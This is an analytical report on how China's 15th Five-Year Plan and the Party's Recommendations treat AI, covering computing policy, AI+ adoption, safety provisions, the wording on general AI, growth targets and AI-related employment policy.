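The Party's Recommendations discuss AI mainly in one paragraph, which the government expanded into three chapters of the Plan. The Central Committee released the Recommendations on 28 October 2025, according to Xinhua's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* is the same document under another English title.

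The main paragraph on AI in the Recommendations is item 14 of 61, which is about building a "Digital China". In it, the Central Committee calls for faster innovation in AI, breakthroughs in its basic theory and core technology, and an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It wants officials to implement AI+ fully, use AI to change how scientists do research, and combine AI with industry, culture, people's livelihoods and social governance. It also calls for better AI laws, policies and ethical guidelines. The Chinese text uses the term for AI (人工智能) eight times, six of them in this paragraph, and never uses the term "general AI". The other two mentions are in a list of fields for cooperation with Belt and Road countries and a list of emerging fields, such as biology, nuclear technology and space, where China should build up its national security capacity.

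In the paragraph's one openly competitive phrase, the Central Committee says it wants China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Someone who saw AI as a race to AGI would probably have used the phrase about the most capable models instead. But the Central Committee also uses it about technology in general a few paragraphs earlier, so it may not have chosen the words for AI very carefully.

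Item 11 is more informative. In it, the Central Committee calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on this list, and the government kept the same six fields in the Plan. Leaders who expected AGI soon and wanted to reach it first might well have added AI. However, the Plan describes the list as covering weak links in supply chains, and leaders may not consider AI models a weak link, since Chinese companies already make good ones. Better chips would also help any effort to build AGI.

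### Xi's explanation

Xi headed the group that drafted the Recommendations, with Premier Li Qiang as one of four deputies. Xi did not mention AI in his speech explaining the text to the Central Committee. He came closest when he discussed new quality productive forces and asked officials to assess whether their projects were feasible and to "refrain from rushing headlong into new initiatives". That advice could apply to local AI projects, but Xi gave no example.

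Xi's silence on AI is weak evidence of how much he cares about it, because the speech was a short guide to seven broad issues and didn't mention chips or quantum technology either. Xi also said that the Recommendations have so few numbers because they are meant as overall guidance, and that the government would work out the necessary figures when it drafted the Plan. So although the Recommendations leave out the Opinion's adoption targets, the Party hadn't necessarily dropped them.

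### Computing power, models and data

NPC Observer (2026), a website that follows the legislature, hosts the draft Plan that delegates received in March 2026, with a notice that the final text published by Xinhua takes precedence. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, provides an English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Chapters 12 to 14 of the Plan's 62 chapters cover AI. Chapter 12 follows the Party's phrase about computing power, algorithms and data, with a section on each.

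The planners call for feasibility studies on ultra-large computing clusters for AI. The Opinion had already listed very large clusters among its tasks, so the Plan's wording is, if anything, more cautious, because a feasibility study leaves open whether anyone will build one. Both a developer who expected ever larger models to lead to AGI and a company serving a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people would need such clusters.

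The planners also encourage the state to buy computing services and users to lease capacity, so that a university laboratory, for example, could rent computing time for a few weeks instead of building its own data centre. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks American chip controls explain much of this. Local governments had raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking the power supply or whether anyone needed them. The Plan gives Beijing more say over where new ones go, and a national network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. The planners also promote public cloud services. Schaefer cites figures that put cloud utilisation at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. Many Chinese organisations run small data centres of their own, which compete for the same scarce AI chips and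 use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can do a lot to reduce waste. If she is right, these provisions are poor evidence of whether leaders expect AGI, since planners who are short of chips would want to use them efficiently for any purpose.

Buying computing services also lets the state favour domestic suppliers. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management says in the same forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. Officials would then treat a Chinese bid of 100 million yuan as if it were 80 million. According to Sun, the developer Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Plan was final because big public contracts effectively require it.

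The section on models is a longer and more technical version of the Opinion's model clause. The planners want better model architectures, more efficient training, and models, chips, cloud services and applications designed to work together. They encourage work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and swarm intelligence (in which many systems coordinate). The half-sentence on general AI comes at the end of this list.

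The planners also want general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop together. A steel company might use a general model to draft contracts and a specialised one to control its furnaces. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the newsletter aisafetychina, takes this as a further sign that the government is not relying only on scaling up large models. That seems right, although a government can support several approaches and still expect one to matter far more than the others.

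The planners promise a national data inventory, collections of text and other material for training AI, and high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance. They also want a system for the "reasonable use" of training data. The Chinese phrase, 合理使用, is also the copyright term for fair use, so the planners may intend to let developers train on some protected works without asking the owners. EUCLERA's translators translated it as "responsible use", which sounds more like a restriction.

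### AI+ in the Plan

Chapter 13 covers AI+ and uses two lists of fields. It opens with the fields that the Party named in the Recommendations, including culture, which was not one of the Opinion's six. A box at the end of the chapter uses the Opinion's six fields and puts culture under people's well-being.

Much of the box resembles the Opinion, and aisafetychina notes that many formulations in the Plan are nearly word for word the same. The Plan also keeps the Opinion's puzzling call for a governance system covering natural persons, digital persons and robots. The planners give concrete uses for AI in the energy industry, such as balancing the power grid and forecasting renewable energy output. They also want centres where shoppers can try out AI products, and a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. They want officials to introduce large language models in government offices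 in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner", which is more cautious wording than they use for factories.

The Opinion's targets of 70 and 90 percent penetration do not appear in the AI chapters or among the Plan's 20 main indicators. The closest indicator is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which the planners expect to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. This measures the size of industries such as cloud computing, so a textile mill that adopted AI would not directly add to it. The planners may have left out the penetration targets because nobody had defined them, or because the Opinion remained in force and they saw no need to repeat it. Either way, officials will not have to report AI penetration as one of the Plan's main indicators.

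| | Opinion (August 2025) | Recommendations (October 2025) | Plan (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields for AI | Science, industry, consumption, livelihoods, governance, global cooperation | Science, industry, culture, livelihoods, social governance | Both lists |
| Adoption targets | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | None | None in the AI chapters or main indicators |
| Very large computing clusters | Among the supporting tasks | Not mentioned | Feasibility studies |
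| Risks named | Black-box models, hallucination, discrimination | None | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches |
| General AI | Absent | Absent | Half a sentence |

The Recommendations look sparse in this table partly because they have the least text on AI, a single paragraph that could not have held most of what is in the Opinion. Their omissions therefore mean less than those of the Plan, whose drafters had three chapters to work with.

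### AI among the frontier sciences

The Plan's part on science also lists AI first in a box of eight frontier fields, which range from nuclear fusion to space exploration. The planners want high-performance AI chips with dependable software, new underlying designs for models, and research on data governance and security. They also want research on algorithms for decision-making and for interpretability, which means working out why a model produced a particular answer. A doctor could use this to check whether a diagnosis rests on a tumour in the scan or on an irrelevant mark left by the scanner. Interpretability is also a standard topic in AI safety, and it addresses the black-box risk mentioned in the Opinion.

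The box sets no budget or deadline for any of this. A separate item on brain science includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is relevant to what the Plan means by general AI.

The Recommendations only list embodied intelligence among possible new sources of growth, while the Plan gives it its own item among ten new industries. The government wants shared sites for training robots in both simulated and physical settings. It also wants models that combine a "large brain" with a "small brain", which in Chinese robotics roughly means one system for planning and another for controlling movement. The main intended product is humanoid robots.

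### The safety provisions

Chapter 14 covers regulation. The planners want to improve AI laws and ethical guidelines, and to strengthen the existing systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security. They also plan to explore rules on who owns what an AI system produces and how to divide liability among developers, operators and users.

The most ambitious provision is for managing risks over the full life cycle of an AI system. For a diagnostic tool, this could mean checking the training data, testing the tool before a hospital buys it, looking for errors while doctors use it, and being able to withdraw it quickly. The planners also include a framework for security monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, which suggests that at least some of them think AI could cause emergencies. According to aisafetychina, the framework closely follows Xi's remarks at a Politburo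 study session in April 2025, so it probably reflects the leadership's own concerns and not just a ministry's.

But the Plan does not describe any such emergency. The only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and privacy breaches, which it commits the government to cracking down on under the law. These are things that people do with data and AI and that the authorities can punish, whereas the Opinion's three risks were all faults in AI systems. Neither list seems meant to cover everything the leadership worries about.

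Neither list includes loss of control, but it came up at the annual meetings where the legislature considered the Plan. The industry minister said AI must remain "under the control of people", and Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control. aisafetychina reports both remarks and considers it sensible to leave specific risks out of a document that must stay relevant for five years. The planners would have had to guess which risks would matter most in 2030. Still, a general framework commits the government to very little until someone decides which risks to monitor.

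For emerging industries, including embodied intelligence, the planners want to try "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that this means letting companies go ahead and intervening quickly once concrete risks appear. She says China has taken a similar approach to generative AI. This could work for deepfakes, since the police can act after the first cases. It would work badly for a failure that did great damage the first time, so the government would have to rely on the early-warning system for that.

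A general AI law does not seem close. In March 2026, the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, almost exactly what it had promised a year before.

### Six mentions, thirty or fifty-two

The previous plan, for 2021–2025, had far less on AI. Concordia AI says that plan presented AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new Plan is oriented towards using AI productively. The new Plan keeps the research, as the frontier-science box shows, but adds a large programme of applications. The old plan also briefly mentioned innovation in AI safety technology, so the new safety provisions are much more detailed but not entirely new.

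Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Plan and six in the old one. Concordia AI refers to "all 30 mentions" in the new Plan. Neither source explains how it counted.

The two published counts differ by 22, and the boxes probably account for most of that gap. In EUCLERA's translation, the box on AI+ and the AI item in the frontier-science box contain 24 mentions between them, partly because "AI+" is in the heading of every field. Some Chinese copies of the Plan online leave the boxes out, so a search of one of those would miss all 24. Differences between the draft and the final text may also contribute to the gap, and so may counting words rather than passages.

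Even a careful count of AI mentions depends on which words are included. A search for 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") misses 数智 ("digital-intelligent"), which the planners often use for digital technology and AI together. It also misses the Chinese terms for agents and embodied intelligence. AI is much more prominent than it was in 2021 whether or not these terms are included, but comparing one author's figure for the old plan with another author's figure for the new one would be a mistake.

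### Is AI the Plan's organising logic?

Triolo argues in the DigiChina forum that AI used to be one priority sector among many and has become "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". He points out that AI+ connects science, industry, culture, public services and governance, and that the planners pair these uses with the computing power, algorithms and data they require. He also sees financial backing for the plans, as major Chinese banks have begun lending more to technology companies and some aim to increase loans to innovative firms by about 30 percent.

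This describes the three AI chapters well, but it fits the Plan as a whole less well. The Plan makes advanced manufacturing the backbone of the industrial system and has long passages on railways, reservoirs and power lines that would look much the same without AI. None of its 20 main indicators is about AI. The chips and machine tools on the list for "unconventional measures" would be priorities anyway, because China wants to depend less on foreign suppliers.

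Timing also explains much of the contrast with 2021. As Triolo notes, officials wrote the previous plan before generative AI became the main field of technological competition and before the American chip controls that began in 2022. Almost any government writing a technology plan in 2026 would give AI more space than it did five years earlier, whether or not it expected AGI.

The Plan's call to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" appears in its opening chapter and is about China's development as a whole. Chorzempa cites it as an example of race language in the Plan and compares that language with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The closest equivalent in the AI chapters is the Party's phrase about the commanding heights, which is about industrial applications.

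## What does the Plan's line on general AI mean?

The Plan's line on general AI is a twelve-character clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which reads word for word as "explore general AI development path". The clause was already in the draft the government submitted to the legislature on 5 March 2026. The Party's Recommendations from the previous October did not use the term "general AI", so officials must have added it in between.

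English versions of these twelve characters vary. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report on the draft, has "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* has "general artificial intelligence". Johanna Costigan writes of "development pathways toward general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Someone who read only Xinhua would conclude that the Chinese government had mentioned AGI by name, while a reader of Costigan alone might think the planners meant something like today's chatbots.

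Translations differ partly because English needs words that the Chinese clause doesn't contain. The clause has no preposition, so a translator has to choose between paths "toward" general AI, which makes it a goal, and paths "for" developing it, which could apply to an industry that already exists. Chinese nouns also have no plural form, so 路径 could mean one path or several.

The official text from the National People's Congress (2026) does not include the word "actively" (积极) in the line on general AI, so any translator who writes "actively explore" has added it. The planners do write "actively explore" elsewhere, about using digital technology to improve local healthcare.

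### General-purpose AI or AGI?

In its weaker sense, the Chinese term for general AI means a system that can do many kinds of task. A hospital might use one model to draft letters, translate leaflets and summarise patients' records, and the model would count as general even if the staff did each job better. In its stronger sense, the term means AGI, which could take over nearly all the thinking that the hospital's doctors, accountants and managers do.

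General AI in the weaker sense already exists, and some Chinese publications use the term that way. An article in China Electronics News (2024) said that AI had entered a stage of general AI represented by large models, and urged China to seize the "window" for developing general AI during the new Plan's five years. CCID (2025) used market figures for large language models to describe the "general AI industry". One chapter of its report covers the industry's "development path" (发展路径), the same phrase the Plan uses. If the planners used "general AI" in this sense, the clause means little more than working out how to develop the large-model business.

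The rest of the Plan gives this some support. It describes satellite computers, electronic components and quantum computers as 通用 ("general"), each time meaning that they have many uses. But 通用人工智能 is also the standard Chinese translation of AGI, whatever 通用 means in other phrases.

Other Chinese writers use the term for something that does not exist yet. Lü, Li and Chen (2024), in *Moving from GPT to AGI*, treat GPT models as early signs of a future AGI and put the Chinese term beside the English abbreviation. One of them works at a centre under the NDRC, the agency that coordinates AI+. All three expect AGI to become infrastructure that every industry uses, so even people who clearly mean AGI can describe it in the language of AI+.

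The ambitious sense has some official standing too. The AGI institute that the city of Beijing backed in 2020 has 通用人工智能 in its name. The institute, founded by the computer vision researcher Zhu Songchun, says it set up a national key laboratory for general AI with Peking University in 2023. In 2024 it presented "Tong Tong", a virtual little girl it called the world's first "general intelligent person", and the city government mentioned her in that year's work report. This also shows how loosely the word "general" can be used, since nobody outside the institute seems to think that China achieved AGI in 2024.

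The best evidence for what the planners meant by general AI is their next sentence, where they call existing systems "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) and want them developed alongside models for particular industries. If general AI meant these same systems, the planners would have switched terms between sentences and asked officials to explore a path for something they were already promoting. So they probably meant AI well beyond today's models, but not necessarily a machine that matches people at nearly everything, since the clause doesn't specify that level.

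Xinhua's translation, "artificial general intelligence", fits this reading, although its translators may have just used the usual dictionary equivalent. The newsletter aisafetychina cautions that the Chinese term does not necessarily carry the connotations of "AGI" in English. That seems right, and the vagueness was probably convenient, because both a ministry that wants to support model companies and a laboratory that wants money for AGI can cite the clause.

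### What else the planners want to explore

The Plan often uses the verb "explore." The planners want to explore long-term funding for research, new ways of regulating emerging industries, rules on who owns what an AI system produces, and spring and autumn breaks for schoolchildren. The verb means that the government has not decided how to do something, or how widely, and it lets officials try things without having to deliver a result. The planners use it even for things that are clearly possible, such as school breaks, so it is poor evidence that they doubt whether general AI is possible.

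It does show that they were not ready to promise anything. Compare the verbs they chose for other goals in the official text:

| Goal | Chinese verb | English |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AI theory and core AI technology | 加快突破 | Accelerate breakthroughs |
| Fault-tolerant quantum computer | 研制 | Develop |
| Very large AI computing clusters | 论证建设 | Study the case for building |
| AI-driven methods of scientific research | 加快探索 | Accelerate exploration |
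| Digital technology in local healthcare | 积极探索 | Actively explore |
| General AI | 探索 | Explore |
| Spring and autumn school breaks | 探索推行 | Explore introducing |

These verbs do not form a strict scale, and the drafters may sometimes have varied them for style. But "accelerate" is so common in the Plan that its absence from the line on general AI is meaningful. Martin Chorzempa writes in DigiChina that the planners call for faster development or diffusion of AI on "point after point." They used the word for the basic theory of AI earlier in the same section, and for AI-driven science in the box on AI+, so they could easily have used it for general AI.

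The two stronger commitments near the top of the table also concern things an engineer could specify. A physicist can test whether a quantum computer is fault-tolerant, meaning it corrects its own errors faster than they build up. Chinese officials have not agreed on a comparable test for general AI, so nobody could have shown that they had carried out an instruction to "develop general AI".

### One path or several?

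Trivium China takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing thinks there may be ways other than scaling to reach more general AI. Scaling, the approach the leading American companies have relied on, means making models more capable mainly by training them with more data and computing power. Concordia AI likewise thinks the phrase doesn't imply confidence in any single route, or suggest a near-term date.

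Both interpretations rely on the English plural, but the Chinese clause on general AI has no word indicating several routes. The planners use such words elsewhere. For nuclear fusion, they call for feasibility tests of "multiple technology pathways" (多技术路径), and for future industries in general, they want to explore "diverse" technology routes. The State Council had also used "multi-path" (多路径) in the Opinion's clause on models.

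Trivium's conclusion is probably still correct, for other reasons. People do not usually talk of exploring a path they already know. In the same section, the planners call for better model architectures and more efficient training, and the list just before the clause includes embodied and swarm intelligence, which are not just larger language models. But the evidence that the planners are interested in several routes comes from the section as a whole, and the clause on general AI adds little.

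This openness is also compatible with very different expectations. Planners might doubt scaling because they think AGI is far away, or because they think a route that needs less computing power is close and that China, with fewer advanced chips, has the most to gain from finding it.

### Was this the first mention of AGI?

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), written the day after the draft came out, calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. It says the matter is sensitive because American policymakers see a race to AGI as a driving force of technology policy and are still arguing about Beijing's intentions.

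Concordia AI is more careful, calling the clause the first appearance of the term in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a 2023 session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. The session came soon after ChatGPT's release, when many people in China used the term for large models, and the Politburo may have meant the same.

Chinese AI plans have used the same Chinese words since 2017, earlier than either account suggests. The term seems new only if a translator renders the early uses as "general-purpose AI" and the latest one as "AGI". Its inclusion in a five-year plan is new, however, so a city that wants to fund AGI research can now cite a line in one.

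The Politburo had already used the term "general AI" by 2025, so the Party knew it when drafting the Recommendations. It either chose to leave the term out or did not think it important enough for the document's one paragraph on AI. The government then put it in the Plan. This could mean that the ministries were keener on general AI than the Party leadership was, or just that the Plan was longer and had room for it.

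### Is the line too short to be serious?

The forum post's author considers AGI the most important invention in history and infers from the line's brevity that the drafters did not understand AGI. But brevity is weak evidence of that. The drafters presumably know what fusion is, yet they gave it only one item in a box, and they gave a research station on the Moon half a sentence.

The level of detail is a better test, and it gives the post more support. The fusion item lists the tritium fuel cycle, radiation tests on materials, powerful lasers and superconducting magnets. Whoever wrote it had talked to people who work on fusion. The clause on general AI mentions no research problem, facility or milestone, so someone could have written it without any particular idea of what general AI would be or how it would affect the economy.

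But people who understood AGI very well could have written the same twelve characters. They might have disagreed about how to get there and settled on "explore" as a compromise. They might also have wanted to avoid more of the wasteful local spending that followed the 2017 plan. The vague wording is about equally consistent with ignorance, disagreement and caution.

Costigan offers a more sympathetic explanation, that Beijing accepts AGI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers but will not stake the country's future on it. She thinks a modest mention is prudent because rejecting the possibility of AGI is almost as extreme as insisting that it is about to arrive. She also sees the mention as a message to companies and investors. They may talk about AGI, as DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng does when he says he hopes to build it, but they should not expect the state to make it the centre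 of AI policy.

This fits the proportions of the Plan well, but it fits Costigan's own translation less well. She argues that the Chinese term is about how many uses an AI tool has, whereas American definitions of AGI are about human-like intelligence. Yet she also reads "pathways" to mean that general AI is a longer-term goal that will take a few years. If the term only meant a tool with many uses, China would not have to wait, because its companies already sell such tools. Her view of the timing makes more sense if the planners meant something closer to AGI.

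Costigan also argues from the term's absence from the 2026 work report. This argument is reasonable but not strong, because the premier has to tell the legislature a year later how the year's tasks went. He could report that more factories were using agents, but it is hard to see what he could report about exploring a path to general AI, even if he thought it urgent.

### A "brain-inspired general intelligence system"

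The planners mention general intelligence a second time, in the box on frontier science. The item on brain research covers how the brain thinks, tools for measuring nerve activity, and treatments for brain diseases. The item ends with 构建类脑通用智能系统, which Euclera translates as "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

Costigan calls the clause on general AI "as close to a mention of AGI as the FYP gets", but the item on a system modelled on the brain is arguably closer. She says American definitions of AGI stand out for their emphasis on human-like intelligence, and a system modelled on the brain is more obviously human-like than a "general AI" that could be a versatile tool. The wording of the brain item is also stronger, because officials are supposed to build that system but only to explore a path for general AI.

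Analysts may have missed the item because it has the words for "general intelligence" (通用智能) but not the word for "artificial" (人工), so a search for "AI" or "general AI" in Chinese would not find it. Neither Trivium nor Concordia AI discusses it in their accounts of the Plan.

Still, the item is less dramatic than it sounds. "Build" (构建) is a routine verb in the Plan, and the planners also use it for markets, governance systems and data rules. Brain-inspired research is a broad field that includes chips that imitate how nerve cells signal, mainly to save energy. A laboratory could put several of these chips into a computer and call it a brain-inspired general intelligence system. The institute behind Tong Tong has shown that such a claim can get into a government report.

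Chinese planners have also been hopeful about this field for a long time. In its 2017 national AI plan, the State Council described brain-inspired intelligence as ready to take off. Nine years later, it was the last goal in an item mostly about medicine and neuroscience. The planners seem to be continuing to fund a long-running research interest, not announcing a secret AGI programme. Some analysts, however, think brain-inspired and embodied research could be part of a distinct Chinese route to general AI.

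The item does weaken one version of the tool reading, that the planners saw AI only as a way to raise productivity in factories and clinics. Planners with that view would have had little reason to ask neuroscientists for a general intelligence system. At least some of the people who contributed to the Plan wanted the state to support general intelligence research for its own sake.

### Official wording since March 2026

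It is unclear whether national documents have expanded on the clause since March 2026. Local plans could turn it into projects with budgets. Chongqing is a useful case because the city is so eager to beat the national AI+ targets. Its Development and Reform Commission's draft plan for 2026–2030, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, has chapters on uses of AI, industry, research, computing power and data, international cooperation and safety. None of the chapter or section headings mentions general AI. The closest is a section on speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of agents, which presumably means agents that improve through their own experience.

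The headings suggest that Chongqing's officials did not treat the national clause as a call to launch their own general AI programme, though they did treat the adoption targets as a call to promise faster adoption. Headings are limited evidence, since the chapter on research could still contain a sentence on general AI.

Chinese officials were also restrained about a stronger term in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. According to Washington, both governments had agreed to the term, which usually means AI far more capable than people. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the American term and did not reject it. It may have preferred "AI" because the word covers more subjects, or because it did not want to adopt a White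 House slogan. Either reason would explain the choice, whether or not Beijing believes superintelligence is coming.

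## What growth and job losses do the planners expect from AI?

No official text forecasts how AI will affect Chinese growth or employment. The Plan's targets are the next best evidence, since planners who expected AI to transform the economy by 2030 would probably have allowed for it in their numbers for output, energy and jobs.

The Plan's indicator for GDP growth has no number. In EUCLERA's translation, the planners promise to keep growth within "a reasonable range" and to set a target each year. They also want GDP per person to double between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7 percent a year. According to Trivium China, the leadership wants GDP growth to average at least 4.5 percent up to 2035. The planners want spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 percent a year, compared with 9.1 percent in 2025.

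Economists who study whether AI could cause "explosive growth" often define it as growth of 30 percent a year. China's output would be 1.25 times as large after five years of 4.5 percent growth and 3.7 times as large after five years of 30 percent growth. At 30 percent a year, income per person would double in less than three years, so a planner who expected such growth soon would be unlikely to set a goal of doubling it in fifteen years.

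The target for the digital industries also looks ordinary. Their share of GDP is meant to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030, which requires them to grow by about 7.5 percent a year if the whole economy grows by 4.5 percent. The previous plan, which the legislature approved in March 2021, aimed for a slightly faster rise of 2.2 percentage points in five years. It also had the same wording on GDP growth and the same 7 percent minimum for research spending. ChatGPT came out 20 months after that plan was approved, and the planners apparently saw no reason to change the GDP or research target because of it.

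### Ten trillion yuan

The NDRC has published one large projection for AI itself, more than 10 trillion yuan in AI-related output by 2030. China's GDP passed 140 trillion yuan in 2025 and would reach about 174 trillion by 2030 at 4.5 percent growth, before inflation. Ten trillion would be just under 6 percent of that. AI's share of GDP would be smaller if the NDRC is counting companies' sales, because sales include parts and services firms buy from each other, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds.

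The 10 trillion yuan projection is for "AI-related" industry, presumably a much wider category than "core" AI. It could include, for example, the full price of a car with an AI assistant, so a good part of the 10 trillion may exist already. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) cites official figures that put China's core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Going from 1.2 trillion to 10 trillion in five years would take growth of about 53 percent a year, but this rate may overstate the expected growth because the two figures presumably cover different categories.

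Even if all the growth were real, the total would mostly measure what companies earn from selling AI and products that contain it, so, like the digital industries' share of GDP, it would miss most of the gains in firms that only use AI. The State Council's Opinion sets a broader goal, for the intelligent economy to be an "important growth pole" by 2030, but attaches no number to it. The phrase suggests one major source of growth among several.

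### Are the targets forecasts?

Chinese growth targets are political commitments, and planners set them low enough to meet because missing a target embarrasses the leadership and exceeding it does not. The indicators for growth, productivity and research are also "anticipatory" rather than binding. A planner who privately expected growth of 10 percent would still have good reason to write "a reasonable range". The 2035 goal is even weaker evidence of what planners expect from AI, because Xi had already raised the idea in 2020 of doubling income by then.

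This objection takes away most of the force of the GDP comparison. It works less well against the Plan's binding targets for energy and carbon, which make sense only if the economy grows at a certain speed. The planners want carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP to fall by 17 percent over the five years. They also want China to meet its carbon goal on schedule, which means that total emissions must peak before 2030. Whether both can happen depends on growth:

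| Growth per year | GDP in 2030, in 2025 prices | Emissions in 2030 if each yuan of GDP emits 17% less |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 174 trillion yuan | 3% above 2025 |
| 10% | 225 trillion yuan | 34% above 2025 |
| 30% | 520 trillion yuan | About three times the 2025 level |

At 4.5 percent growth, the two targets roughly fit together. At 30 percent, the economy would be 3.7 times as large after five years, and emissions per unit of GDP would have to fall by about 73 percent just to keep total emissions flat. The planners also want energy production capacity to rise by 13 percent, from 5.13 billion to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal equivalent, which would be far too little for an economy of that size. Planners can safely set a growth target too low, but if they plan for too little energy, factories and data centres could be left without power.

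So the planners are almost certainly planning for ordinary growth from 2026 to 2030. We can't infer from this how likely they think faster growth is, because even someone who gave explosive growth a one-in-ten chance would plan power stations for ordinary growth. We also can't infer much about whether they expect AGI, since a company could build it in 2029 and the economy might need many years to absorb it.

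The planners may also be counting on AI for much of the ordinary growth. If the economy would grow by only 3 percent a year without AI, a target of 4.5 percent would require AI to supply a third of all growth, which is a lot for one technology. The planners say only that total factor productivity should "rise steadily", and they have not published an estimate of growth without AI. The targets are therefore good evidence that the planners do not expect explosive growth by 2030, but poor evidence that they expect AI to contribute little.

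### Fewer workers

The main reason to want more output per worker is that China will have fewer workers. In August 2025, Trivium China put the share of people over 60 at about 22 percent and cited a forecast of 32.5 percent for 2035. The population peaked at roughly 1.41 billion in 2021 and could fall by 100 to 200 million by 2050. Chinese women had 1.0 children on average in 2024, less than half the 2.1 needed to keep the population stable. Even a baby boom starting in 2026 would not add workers until the 2040s.

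The decline in the workforce already shows in the Plan's own figures. Labour productivity, which is output per worker, grew by 6.1 percent in 2025, while GDP grew by 5 percent. Output per worker can grow faster than total output only if the number of workers falls, in this case by about 1 percent. The planners want labour productivity to keep growing faster than GDP until 2030. The country would meet that target even with very slow growth, as long as the workforce kept shrinking, so the target is not necessarily a bet on technology.

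AI is only one of the planners' answers to ageing. They also want to raise the retirement age gradually, create more jobs that suit older people, and lift the average schooling of working-age people from 11.3 to 11.7 years. A government that expected machines to do most work by the late 2030s would have less need to keep people working longer, although later retirement also saves money on pensions.

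China is short of workers and short of jobs at the same time, which complicates the demographic argument for AI. In September 2026 urban unemployment was 5.2 percent overall but 18 percent among non-students aged 16 to 24, according to *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet udn. About 70 percent of unemployed young people are graduates, according to the Shanghai researcher Nie Riming, quoted in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*. A chatbot that replaces junior office staff makes it harder for these graduates to find work and does not help a nursing home that cannot find carers. A robot that lifts patients would help the nursing home, but today's AI is much better at office work than at lifting patients.

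### The first employment provisions

In the Opinion, the State Council asked for AI skills training and for assessments of the risk AI applications pose to employment. It also wanted to steer innovation towards uses likely to create jobs. It did not estimate how many jobs AI would create or destroy.

The planners made full employment a "priority objective" of the Plan and promised to assess how major policies and projects affect jobs. They want to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 percent, the same ceiling as in 2021, and want pay to rise in line with labour productivity. If AI soon did most of the work, output per worker would rise sharply while employers needed fewer people, and pay would probably fall behind. So the planners presumably expect Chinese companies to keep needing workers, though any government would like to promise that pay will keep up.

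In June 2026, the State Council followed with an employment plan for 2026–2030. Only one of its 32 measures is mainly about AI, and that one is about using AI to create jobs and improve employment services. The last measure includes a system for warning of AI-related job risks and responding to them. It also lets local governments that can afford it set up reserve funds for employment emergencies. Much of the rest concerns older problems, such as keeping people employed in textiles and construction. The council treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a "bottom line", meaning a minimum that officials must meet.

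### The policy on AI and jobs

The labour ministry said on 27 January 2026 that it would issue a separate policy on AI and employment, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). In March the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, said AI was profoundly affecting employment and that her ministry was still studying what to do, ET Net reported. The State Council's General Office released the policy on 23 October, as an opinion dated a week earlier.

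The employment plan has 18 tasks in six areas (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Only about a third of them deal directly with lost jobs. The others are mainly about new occupations, training, help for small firms, better job centres and workers' rights. The plan is therefore less defensive than it sounds in the headline of Zhang and Fan's (2026) Caixin report, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*.

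The most important defensive task is deciding where and how fast to use AI. The State Council wants officials to put AI first into jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, it wants them to be careful about the "scope, intensity and pace" of adoption, to spare workers as much as possible. This can conflict with the Opinion's adoption targets, and the council does not explain what local officials should do when it does. A city with many garment factories, for example, could cite a State Council document to justify automating them either quickly or slowly.

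The council also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period". A bank that wanted to replace its call centre with AI would warn staff in advance and help them move to other work. The council does not say how long the period should last or who should pay for it. Udn reports that companies must explore such a system, but the Chinese verb is 鼓励, "encourage", so the measure is voluntary.

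The requirement to assess job risks is somewhat firmer. If an AI project needs the government's permission to enter a market and might eliminate many jobs, officials should assess the effect on employment when they review it. A fleet of driverless taxis would be one example. For other projects, officials should assess the effect according to "actual conditions", which leaves them free to do so very rarely. The council does not say that a bad result should stop a project.

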